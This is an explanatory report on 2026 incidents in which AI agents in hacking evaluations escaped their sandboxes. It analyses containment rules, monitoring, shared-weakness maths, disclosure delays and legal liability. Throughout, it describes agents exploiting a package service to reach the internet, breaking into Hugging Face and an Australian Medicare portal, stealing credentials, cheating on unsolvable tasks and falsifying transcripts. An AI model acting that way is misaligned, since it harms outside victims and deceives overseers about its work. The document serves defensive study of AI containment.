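Irregular is in a particularly awkward position because the developers are its customers. It says it delayed its account of the incidents until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. Google had not yet commented. Whatever the reason, the public had to wait for the customers to speak, and a contractor that spoke first might have lost their business.

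A government institute does not need the developers' money, but politicians can restrict it. In June 2026, US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. If the reports were right, outside experts would find it much harder to judge the quality of CAISI's work.

More time for outside testing before release would not have caught the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators therefore want outside testing to start during training. Evaluators might then catch problems earlier, but they would need more access from the same companies and would be handling models that people know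 even less about.

### What would count as proof

A penetration tester's certificate is evidence of skill at attacking, which is useful for designing a test. Showing that a team can contain a test would require an independent auditor to inspect the actual environment and try to escape from it. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, but only after the attack.

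An audit of the network alone might have found the open connection at Irregular, but not the confusion at OpenAI over whether to stop the June run. The auditor should also ask who receives an alarm, who can halt the test, and what happens if that person is asleep. The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover these questions.

An audit also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap. A good result is evidence only about the environment on the day of the audit, so evaluators have to repeat the important checks before each run.

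Rehearsing shutdowns would test staff as well as equipment. An evaluator could plant a harmless sign of an escape without warning the on-call staff, then measure how long they take to notice it and stop every run. A rehearsal before July might have exposed the weaknesses that made OpenAI's shutdown slow and incomplete.

One successful rehearsal proves little. If a team passes n independent drills without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is

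1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After a team passes 10 surprise drills without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and after 30 it could still be about 10%. A team that held one drill a week would need about seven months to reach 30, and would have to restart the count after any major change to its staff, network or the models it tests.

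## Rules for containing tests of offensive AI

An auditor needs rules to check a test against, and most of the detailed ones appeared only after the July incidents. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposed a framework for outside evaluators in May, on behalf of a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank. An industry brief on security practices for AI agents followed in June and appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. In August, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each published rules in response to failures in their own tests.

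The table shows where the main rules stood at the end of August, by each organisation's own account.

| Rule | Failure it answers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access without a specific reason | Agents attacked strangers over open connections | In force at Anthropic, its outside testers and AISI, and at OpenAI for high-risk work |
| Two independent network barriers | Flaws in one service let agents out | In force at OpenAI for high-risk work |
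| Shared services count as part of the boundary | The package service had its own route to the internet | Under way at OpenAI |
| Check for open routes before every evaluation | Nobody noticed an open connection | In force at Anthropic and its outside testers |
| State the scope in every prompt | Prompts set no limits on where to attack | In force at Anthropic and its outside testers |
| Confirm that every task has a solution | Agents that could not finish looked elsewhere | In force at Anthropic and its outside testers; under way at AISI |
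| Monitor runs live and end those that leave the scope | Staff found attacks days or months later | In force at Anthropic and its outside testers; under way at AISI |
| Pause within 30 minutes unless the alarm is false | Staff let a suspicious run continue | In force at OpenAI |
| Stop a run automatically if nobody answers | Stopping the July runs took hours | Promised by OpenAI |

OpenAI puts all its measures under the heading "Changes made", although some of them are tools that it is still developing.

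### Closing the network and checking that it is closed

Anthropic's default for hacking tests is a sandbox that can connect only to the servers running the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, so the agent can't take them. If a tester wants internet access for an unreleased model, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope.

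This is easy in a simple capture-the-flag task, because the tester can put everything the agent needs inside the sandbox. It is harder when the agent has to choose its own tools, because the tester must guess which ones it will pick and store copies in advance.

OpenAI uses technical controls to prevent high-risk work from reaching the internet, directly or indirectly. When such work needs material from the web, the agent may use only a service that holds stored copies. Other research can use the same service to fetch live pages, but only case by case.

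OpenAI also puts two separate network barriers around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding group of computers. The July attack shows why the two must not have the same exceptions. One agent took control of the machine that hosted its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls still kept it off the internet. The agent then got out through the package service, which those controls allowed it to reach.

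Treating shared services as part of the boundary means protecting each one as carefully as the sandbox, or not using it. OpenAI was isolating, restricting or replacing such services when it published its report. The company chose a shared package service partly because it made installing software more reliable, so researchers may lose some of that reliability.

Before a run, testers can check the sandbox simply by trying to reach an outside address from inside it. Anthropic asks its testers to go further and have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this trial closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

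AISI has used AI models in a similar way to find configuration errors in its research cloud. The methods that took the most human work gave the clearest results.

Having a model try to escape a sandbox is a good way to find obvious holes, but it can't show that the sandbox is safe enough for a very large evaluation. To show with 95% confidence that a model escapes in fewer than one run in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without an escape. Irregular typically has two or three days to run a few thousand simulations, so it could not fit that many attempts into the same schedule.

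### Scope, solvable tasks and fictional names

Anthropic wants every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It also wants testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, but a claim would then be false, and the agent may decide that the internet it has found is simulated.

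Agreeing on a clear scope can take longer than the few minutes needed to write one. An unnamed source told Axios that the sandbox in the outside tests had internet access to make the results realistic. The source added that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run. Irregular plans to use written agreements, which should reveal such disagreements before the agent starts.

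Confirming that a task has a solution can be difficult. The best proof is that somebody has already solved it in the intended way, but evaluators particularly want tasks that no model has solved, because those can distinguish a new model from its predecessors. Dropping all 198 unsolved tasks from ExploitGym would probably have removed many of the reasons OpenAI's agents had to cheat, but it would also have removed the most informative part of the benchmark.

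A test designer can keep hard tasks in a test by writing a reference solution for each. This takes expert time and works best when the designer planted the weakness. For a real flaw that might not be exploitable, the designer has to build the exploit first and then guard it.

Anthropic asks only that a task be solvable "in principle", so a designer could give a good argument that a solution exists instead of producing one. This is a reasonable compromise, though the designer may be wrong. Testers also need to watch the target during the run, since a task can become impossible after it starts. OpenAI says unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that tasks are solvable across its very large training runs.

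Stricter scoring can help when a task has an unintended solution. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, advise evaluators to review any high score that they can't explain independently. Such reviews would catch some stolen answers, but only after the agent had stolen them.

Fictional targets also need safe names. Irregular plans to recheck its invented names before each run, but using domain names that nobody can register would be safer. In 1999, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, reserved endings such as .test, .example and .invalid for testing and documentation. If a faulty sandbox let an agent reach the internet, these names would not lead it to a real company.

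Neither Irregular's list of measures nor Anthropic's practices for outside testers mentions reserved domain names. The disadvantage of these names is that an agent can tell from a target's .test ending that it is in a test. Evaluators who need a convincing name could register an ordinary one for a few dollars, so that any stray attack reaches a site they control.

This would have protected the website that shared its address with Irregular's fictional company, but not the two developers in AISI's incident, because their details matched other words in the exercise. It also does not stop an agent from searching the web for a company's name and finding somebody similar.

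### Watching the run and stopping it

During its pause, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors internal hacking tests for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must also run a monitor and give it the scope of the exercise, so that it can distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anyone else.

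Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its past incidents. But it built the monitors after it had seen those incidents, and the next incident may involve different behaviour.

OpenAI relies more on people, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. The most serious alarms page someone at any hour, and that person may end the run. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

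Under this rule, OpenAI's staff should have paused the suspicious run on 27 June without first having to prove that it was dangerous.

Notification and review together can still take an hour. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious package that was public for roughly an hour, long enough for outside systems to run it. A monitor that blocks the action is clearly better in such a case, while a 30-minute review is better suited to activity that builds up over hours or days.

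OpenAI is also working on a system to end evaluations if paged staff don't respond soon enough. Until it is ready, the response to a serious alarm at night depends on someone waking up. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt every run of a particular kind at once, which would have helped in July, when it missed a version of the research model and had to stop it later.

The main drawback of close supervision is false alarms. Suppose a developer makes 5,000 runs in three days and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would have 50 false alarms to review, about one every 86 minutes. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 25 hours, which a small team could manage. If the monitor wrongly flagged 10%, alarms would come roughly every nine minutes, and staff would either pause most of the evaluation or start dismissing alarms too quickly.

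A monitor that wrongly stops test runs can make a model look weaker than it is. Evaluators can repeat the interrupted runs, but that won't help if the monitor keeps blocking a legitimate method of attack. They need to report how many runs the monitor stopped and check a sample of them by hand.

If a monitor ends a run during training and the model loses its reward, the model may learn to avoid the monitor while continuing the behaviour that triggered it. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to avoid creating that incentive.

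While putting the rules in place, Anthropic briefly stopped its internal hacking tests of unreleased models and paused riskier training exercises for several weeks. Some of those exercises were still waiting for manual review or a newer classifier at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused some model work over safety concerns.

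### Who holds the models and the exploits

A closed network doesn't protect a model from the people who have permission to use it. Anthropic gives hacking evaluators, and some partners with early access, models with reduced safeguards. In August it was still preparing rules for the partners who use Mythos 5 for other purposes, and building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new rules require.

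OpenAI promised on 4 August to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for reduced safeguards and how it expects them to handle login details. It did not say then what the new rules would be.

The reported leak of Claude Mythos Preview in April shows how hard it is to control access to a model through other companies. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private chat group had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices.

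Bloomberg's evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said in April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Anthropic's statement supports Bloomberg's report but does not fully confirm it.

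David Lindner of Contrast Security thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If, for illustration, each of 3,000 people had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%. With 30 people, it would be about 3%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but a leak to a chat group is weak evidence of that.

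A list of approved organisations is a weak safeguard if each can admit hundreds of people. This applies to capability evaluations as well as to defensive programmes like Mythos Preview. Anthropic or its supplier could limit access to named people, check every request against the list of names and remove names when a project ends, rather than rely on a secret location.

Theft of the weights would be worse than misuse of a connection to the model, because Anthropic can cut off a user but can't recall a copy. Starting in April, the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It also required its internal services to verify one another's identity before communicating. Stricter access slows researchers' routine work, but probably few of them need the weights themselves day to day.

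Exploits have received less attention. Anthropic's practices for outside testers do not cover how to store a working exploit or when to report a new flaw. Testers could start by handling exploits the way penetration testers handle a client's secrets, encrypting them and erasing them when the work is over.

Evaluators can report an exploit quickly only if they notice it. OpenAI told JFrog about the main flaw in its package service on 6 July, one day after staff found that agents controlled the service. But agents had first used the flaw on 26 June, so OpenAI had evidence of it in its records for ten days before reporting it. Evaluators therefore need to search transcripts for new exploits as well as for escapes.

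Some evaluators also have a reason to delay reporting software flaws. A benchmark of unpublished flaws, which may have cost millions of dollars to assemble, stops being a good test of discovery once the software's makers fix and publish them. That is a poor reason to leave the software's users exposed. It would be better to report each flaw at once and keep an old copy of the software for testing, accepting that later models may have learned the answer.

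Reporting the flaws found in tests can create a lot of work for software makers. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. A small volunteer project could not repair nearly that many, so the evaluator would have to guard the exploits for the unrepaired flaws for longer.

### How much several barriers help

OpenAI and Anthropic both now recommend several layers of protection. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each fail once in 100 runs, and their failures are independent, all three fail together in one run in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

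Now suppose that the barriers also share a weakness, such as one administrator password, which opens all of them once in 1,000 runs. The chance that an agent finds all three open becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.001001

This is about a thousand times higher. The table shows the effect of adding barriers in both situations.

| Barriers | Failure rate if independent | Failure rate with the shared weakness |
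|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With the shared weakness, the second barrier still greatly reduces the risk, but the third reduces it by only about 9% and the fourth by almost nothing. An evaluator who already has two barriers should usually look for weaknesses they share before adding a third.

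With three independent barriers, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one complete failure in 141,006 runs, the number in Anthropic's July review. With the shared weakness, the expected number of complete failures is 141. They would probably come in clusters, because a wrong setting stays wrong until somebody corrects it.

Shared weaknesses are often hard to see on a network diagram. Two firewalls may run the same software, or one person may be able to change both. Two companies can also share a weakness, as Anthropic and Irregular did when each could leave the network check to the other.

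If a stronger model gets through each of three independent barriers ten times as often as its predecessor, it gets through all three a thousand times as often. Barriers that were more than adequate for last year's model can therefore suddenly become inadequate.

Ozer and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. In their model, an incident happens only if all five steps occur: the agent looks for a forbidden shortcut, escapes, gains usable access, keeps it, and avoids detection long enough to do damage. They ran the model 100,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, for each of four sets of controls.

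| Controls | Simulated runs that ended in an incident |
|---|---|
| Weak throughout | 2.50% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.87% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.09% |
| Strong controls at every layer | 0.30% |

The researchers chose the inputs themselves instead of fitting them to data, so none of these percentages estimates how often real tests go wrong. To check whether the ranking depended on their choices, they ran 300 further trials, varying every coefficient by up to 25%. Layered controls came out best and weak controls worst in every trial.

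But changing the coefficients doesn't test the model's structure. Monitoring affects two of the five steps and isolation affects only one, which gives monitoring an advantage before the simulation starts. "Strong" isolation also means an average score of about 0.78 out of 1, so the result is weak evidence about a test with no connection at all. The model also leaves out the possibility of a single fault that opens every layer, which is the kind of weakness that matters most in the calculation above. The study illustrates well why evaluators should use several kinds of control, but it isn't a sound basis for choosing between monitoring and disconnection.

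### Full disconnection or realism

Security experts and test designers disagree most about whether models should have internet access during tests. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that blocking access is a matter of "basic control measures". According to one unnamed source in the same article, Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests and won't restore it until there is a new way to contain them.

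Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it reveals less about what they could do. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports the company's view that full testing requires such access. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* includes both experts' recommendation to disconnect tests completely and a warning that stricter tests can reveal less about a model.

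Irregular has a point that disconnected tests leave out some of what an agent can do online. An agent on a closed network can't research a company through public sources, find passwords left online, or route its traffic through outside services. OpenAI's agents did all of these things in July, and their success depended heavily on exposed login details. A test without any of these resources would have underestimated them.

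Evaluators have no right to run the most realistic part of an internet test, in which an agent would deceive a real software developer or use real leaked passwords to enter somebody's account. The added realism doesn't justify doing this without permission. The dispute over internet access is therefore about less harmful uses, such as downloading tools and reading documentation.

Stored copies can replace much of this. In the Toronto worm experiment, for example, software came from a service that only appeared to be online. Evaluators can also plant fake leaked passwords, run mail servers that imitate real ones, and have AI models play the people an agent might try to deceive. AISI simulated attacks on software maintainers in its follow-up study.

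Some realistic targets can be tested without internet access. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses real mobile devices, databases and networks with their normal defences and no planted flaws. An evaluator could put many of these systems on a closed network, though hosted services that depend on their makers' computers would be hard to include.

A simulated internet includes only the leaks and services its designer thought relevant, so a test there may miss what an agent could do on the real internet by combining ones that no designer would have chosen. A detailed simulation also takes a long time to build, and models may recognise it and behave differently.

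Mythos 5 assumed it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. Training and testing models on increasingly realistic copies of the internet may also strengthen this habit, which could make an escaped agent more dangerous unless its training also teaches it to stop when it is unsure.

Allowing an agent to read from the internet but not write to it is a useful compromise, but the agent can still send information out through its page requests. Stored copies of pages are therefore safer than live ones. If a test needs live access, the evaluator could restrict the agent to a short list of sites and have a person approve any action that might affect an outsider.

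Refusing to run these tests would also do harm, but only if the developer intends to use or release the model anyway. The developer would then not know which safeguards the model needed, criminals might discover its abilities first, and defenders would lose the chance to repair flaws that the tests would have revealed. Postponing both the test and the release would delay the work and cost the developer money, but it would not expose the public to an untested model.

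For most models, the best choice is probably to test offline, treat the score as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, and set the release safeguards with some margin above it. Developers would then need to explain what a test with live internet access would add and which decision it could change. If a developer already plans to apply its strongest safeguards, a more realistic test may not change anything.

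### Matching precautions to the model

The strictest precautions would be wasteful for a weak model. Developers already tie release safeguards to thresholds of hacking ability, and the Frontier Model Forum says firms also have to weigh the benefits to defenders. Evaluators could use the same thresholds to set containment, but they would have to choose it before the test measures the model's ability.

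One solution is to start testing every new model under the strictest conditions, with no internet access and short runs, and relax them only after the first results. This delays testing by a few days for models that turn out to be harmless, but it avoids the mistake behind AISI's July incident, in which the institute kept a permissive arrangement from when models were weaker.

The grade should depend on the agent as well as the subject of the test. Most of the August rules concern hacking evaluations, but the first attack that OpenAI recorded on its package service came from an agent assigned to complete a spreadsheet. A model with strong hacking skills still has them when it works on other tasks. OpenAI wants to extend its monitoring to all work in which a model has tools, which would cover such cases.

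Other conditions should raise the grade, including missing safeguards, long runs, many agents working at once and any outside connection. Ozer and colleagues similarly recommend stricter monitoring for more capable agents. In their simulation, incidents rose as agents became more capable and monitoring became weaker together, though that result again reflects the simulation's assumptions.

At present, each developer largely sets its own grades. It knows the model best, but delays hurt its business, so it has a reason to choose a lower grade. An industry body can spread good practice among competitors, but its members have the same incentive.

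OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that strong national institutes such as CAISI should build expertise, test advanced models and work with other countries on shared methods. This would give the decision to people who don't profit from a release. On 4 August, OpenAI also promised to bring together institutes, independent evaluators and other developers within weeks to work on safer testing.

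Government institutes are only a partial answer, because AISI made one of the year's more serious mistakes in a test of its own and CAISI has a small budget for the job. A national institute could set the minimum precautions for each grade, provided that someone else inspects the institute's own tests. Developers could still take more than the minimum precautions.

### Compliance since August

Anthropic resumed outside hacking tests in August with its new practices in place, and it says it follows them internally. It has not explained how it checks that outside testers follow them too. OpenAI's report gives even less information, because some of its rules were unfinished at publication and OpenAI set no dates for completing them.

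Anthropic and AISI have each disclosed further mistakes since August, though neither reported as much damage as occurred in July. METR has agreed to examine Anthropic's four incidents over an initial eight weeks, but a review of past incidents can't show whether the new rules are working.

Anthropic would need at least 70,000 or so runs without a serious incident to be reasonably confident that the new rules had been followed by any fall in the incident rate. Before the rules, it found about one affected run in 23,500. If that rate had not changed and runs were independent, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no incident in about 70,000 runs.

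Those runs would also need careful checking. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months, so a similar failure in September 2026 might not be discovered until April 2027. Developers could give outsiders better evidence sooner by publishing how many tests they have run, how many failed the network check, and how long staff took to stop a run after each serious alarm.

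## Who must be told, and who is liable

A company can't change a stolen password until it learns of the theft. In most of the 2026 incidents, the evidence was in the logs of the company or institute that ran the test, so the victims had to wait for the testers to read the logs and tell them.

### How long the victims waited

"Unclear" marks dates that can't be determined from the public accounts. The last row uses Australian time and concerns a government health portal that an OpenAI agent broke into in June.

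| Test | First intrusion | Tester noticed | Victim told | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April (earliest) | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Unclear | By September |
| Google, at Irregular | May | By late July | Unclear | September |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | Unclear | 29 July | Unclear | 4 August |
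| Meta, at Irregular | Unclear | By late July | Unclear | 5 August |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August (GitHub) | 4 August |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

Where the dates are known, testers mostly took longer to notice an intrusion than to report it. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents. It then sent notices four days after stopping its hacking tests, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, though it was still trying to reach one of the companies when it made the incidents public. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day of its alarm.

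The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that OpenAI and Anthropic held the main evidence and examined it only after something else prompted them to. The firm also says that the victims in both cases failed to spot the activity themselves. That is true of at least two of Anthropic's victims, but not of Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out a week before OpenAI told it whose they were.

If OpenAI had warned Hugging Face on 10 July, Hugging Face could have revoked 14 user credentials that one of OpenAI's agents found that day, before any secrets were taken from its servers. But OpenAI could have sent that warning only if somebody had been reading the agents' message board. In Anthropic's most damaging incident, a prompt warning would have let the victim replace its stolen credentials sooner and warn the users whose email addresses the agent took. European data-protection law gives an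 organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data, starting when the organisation learns of the breach.

### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent turned to the Medicare site, where it read parts of program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

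The OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government health portal was taking a test. OpenAI called the work an "internal evaluation" in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI had not released the model and was evaluating it at the time. Early reports, such as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), said the agent was "conducting research", which could suggest ordinary use. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. Its task was to look up answers and statistics, so containment rules that apply only to hacking tests would not have covered it.

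OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed the agency that runs the portal, Services Australia, 29 days later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also conceded OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". Its staff had a lot to check, since the company has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, but they could probably have sent a short warning in August and added the details later.

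The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear until nine days after the email. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before OpenAI sent the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

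On 16 September, OpenAI published six other cases of misbehaving models under a new reporting framework. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. A late public statement can be sensible, because publishing a flaw before the victim has repaired it would help other attackers. But this doesn't justify delaying a private warning, since other attackers may find the same flaw in the meantime. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it has shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Even if that figure is only roughly right, 29 days was a long time to leave the portal's owner uninformed.

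The government set up a taskforce, ordered a forensic investigation and asked why its own systems had missed the breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. OpenAI's agents had also accessed data on at least four other federal and state websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles considered the activity on three other sites normal, and that the minister responsible wanted the portal's data moved to a newer, better-protected site.

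In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the legislation should reach parliament in 2027.

### When an accident could be a crime

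The main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. When an agent leaves a test environment and accesses an outsider's computer, the lack of authorisation is easy to prove because the owner never agreed to the access.

Proving that the developer accessed the computer is harder. An agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to attribute its actions to the developer. A court might well accept this, since the developer started the agent and gave it tools, much as Morris started his worm. But no court has decided whether a developer is responsible for access by an agent that picked its own target by accident.

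The biggest obstacle to liability is intention. Morris could be guilty without intending any damage because he meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic meant their agents to enter test machines. Carelessness about containment is not enough for guilt, because the Act punishes people who cause damage recklessly, or in some cases without any fault, only if they first gained access intentionally and without authorisation.

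A prosecutor could argue that a developer intends the next attack if it knows its agents are attacking outsiders and lets the test continue. No court has ruled on this argument. The warnings OpenAI received would be weak evidence of such intent, because the company's report does not suggest that staff knew of an attack on an outsider before 20 July.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to a similar result for different reasons. Its basic offence requires a person to make a computer do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing at the time that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer, which would help a prosecutor, because AISI's staff did want their agents to break into something. But they had authorised attacks only on their own range, and the prosecutor would have to prove that someone knew an agent was going beyond it.

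Another section of the British Act covers people who impair a computer recklessly. In English criminal law, people are reckless if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it, so leaving AISI's agents on the open internet might be reckless. But the offence also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised. No court has decided whether knowing that an agent might stray is enough, and the ordinary meaning of "know" suggests it isn't.

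Australian prosecutors would face the same difficulty. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie calls AI agents "a poor fit" for offences of unauthorised access, because a prosecutor must prove what the person or company behind the agent intended or knew. The Australian Federal Police said that nobody had formally reported a crime, that they had not begun a criminal investigation, and that they saw no need for further action at this stage. HeadTopics' report that the Medicare agent broke no current law is therefore too definite.

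The rapid review suggested a new offence to avoid the problem of intent. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit it by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it had developed. Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. Under the proposed offence, a court in the Medicare case would ask why the agent had internet access without the usual safeguards, instead of what anyone at OpenAI intended.

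Hugging Face reported the attack on it to law enforcement. Accounts published up to early December mention no criminal charges, victim lawsuits or settlements over any of the incidents in the table.

Schneier told Inside AI Policy that the failure to arrest OpenAI for illegal hacking is "a test of their power". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, makes a similar complaint in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026): "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." This is true of someone who hacks a health portal on purpose, but a person whose program did it by accident could say, as OpenAI could, that they never intended it. The lack of an investigation is a stronger ground for complaint, since the police can't learn what OpenAI's staff knew without one. The police would probably have at least visited an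 individual suspected of breaking into a government portal.

### Negligence claims and contracts

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the tester owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable tester would have been, and caused a loss, but does not have to prove intent.

There is fairly good evidence that the testers were careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Anthropic told its models, without checking, that they were offline, and AISI started its runs four days after OpenAI's announcement. The later a tester made the same kind of mistake, the harder it would be to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

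Duty and loss are harder to establish. American and English courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, and most of the cost of a break-in is the time people spend investigating and cleaning up. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue, typically if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, but they must prove a violation, including intentional access. The Act bars such suits over negligently designed software. No one knows how judges would apply these rules to an agent that left a test.

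A contract can settle how a developer and its contractor share the costs, for example by making one reimburse the other, but it can't take away the right of someone outside the contract to sue either of them. If Anthropic and Irregular had put the network settings in writing, it would be easier to show which of them had promised to close the connection.

Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their contracts with AI suppliers require notice of incidents that start in a supplier's systems and reach theirs. This could help an organisation with such a contract, but the owner of a little-known website that happens to share a fictional company's name would have no reason to sign one.

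### What reporting laws require

The three main AI laws with incident-reporting rules require developers to report to a government office, but none requires them to tell the victim.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Does it reach internal tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty applies since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Without undue delay | Uncertain for unreleased models |
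| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, but only for very serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Much as in California |

The EU duty covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which include the most capable ones. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The theft of credentials from Hugging Face may not qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific. Developers who sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

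The AI Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public in July, but the internal model behind most of the attack was not. However, European Commission guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, which suggests that some duties begin before release. No court has resolved this conflict.

California's law does cover unreleased models, but it requires developers to report only a few kinds of incidents: certain incidents that kill or injure people, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An ordinary break-in would not count. The Hugging Face attack might, because some agents falsified their transcripts, but OpenAI could reply that the falsification was aimed at a scoring program and that its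 monitors had accurate logs. The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they currently decide whether to notify victims, and that they would welcome a legal duty to report. The government has not settled the deadline, but it may follow an existing Australian rule that gives companies 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the break-in instead of 83, so most of the delay would have remained.

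### Protect testers or make them pay?

A legal safe harbour protects people from punishment if they meet certain conditions. The argument for giving evaluators one is that fear of prosecution could stop useful tests, which even Schneier wants to see continue.

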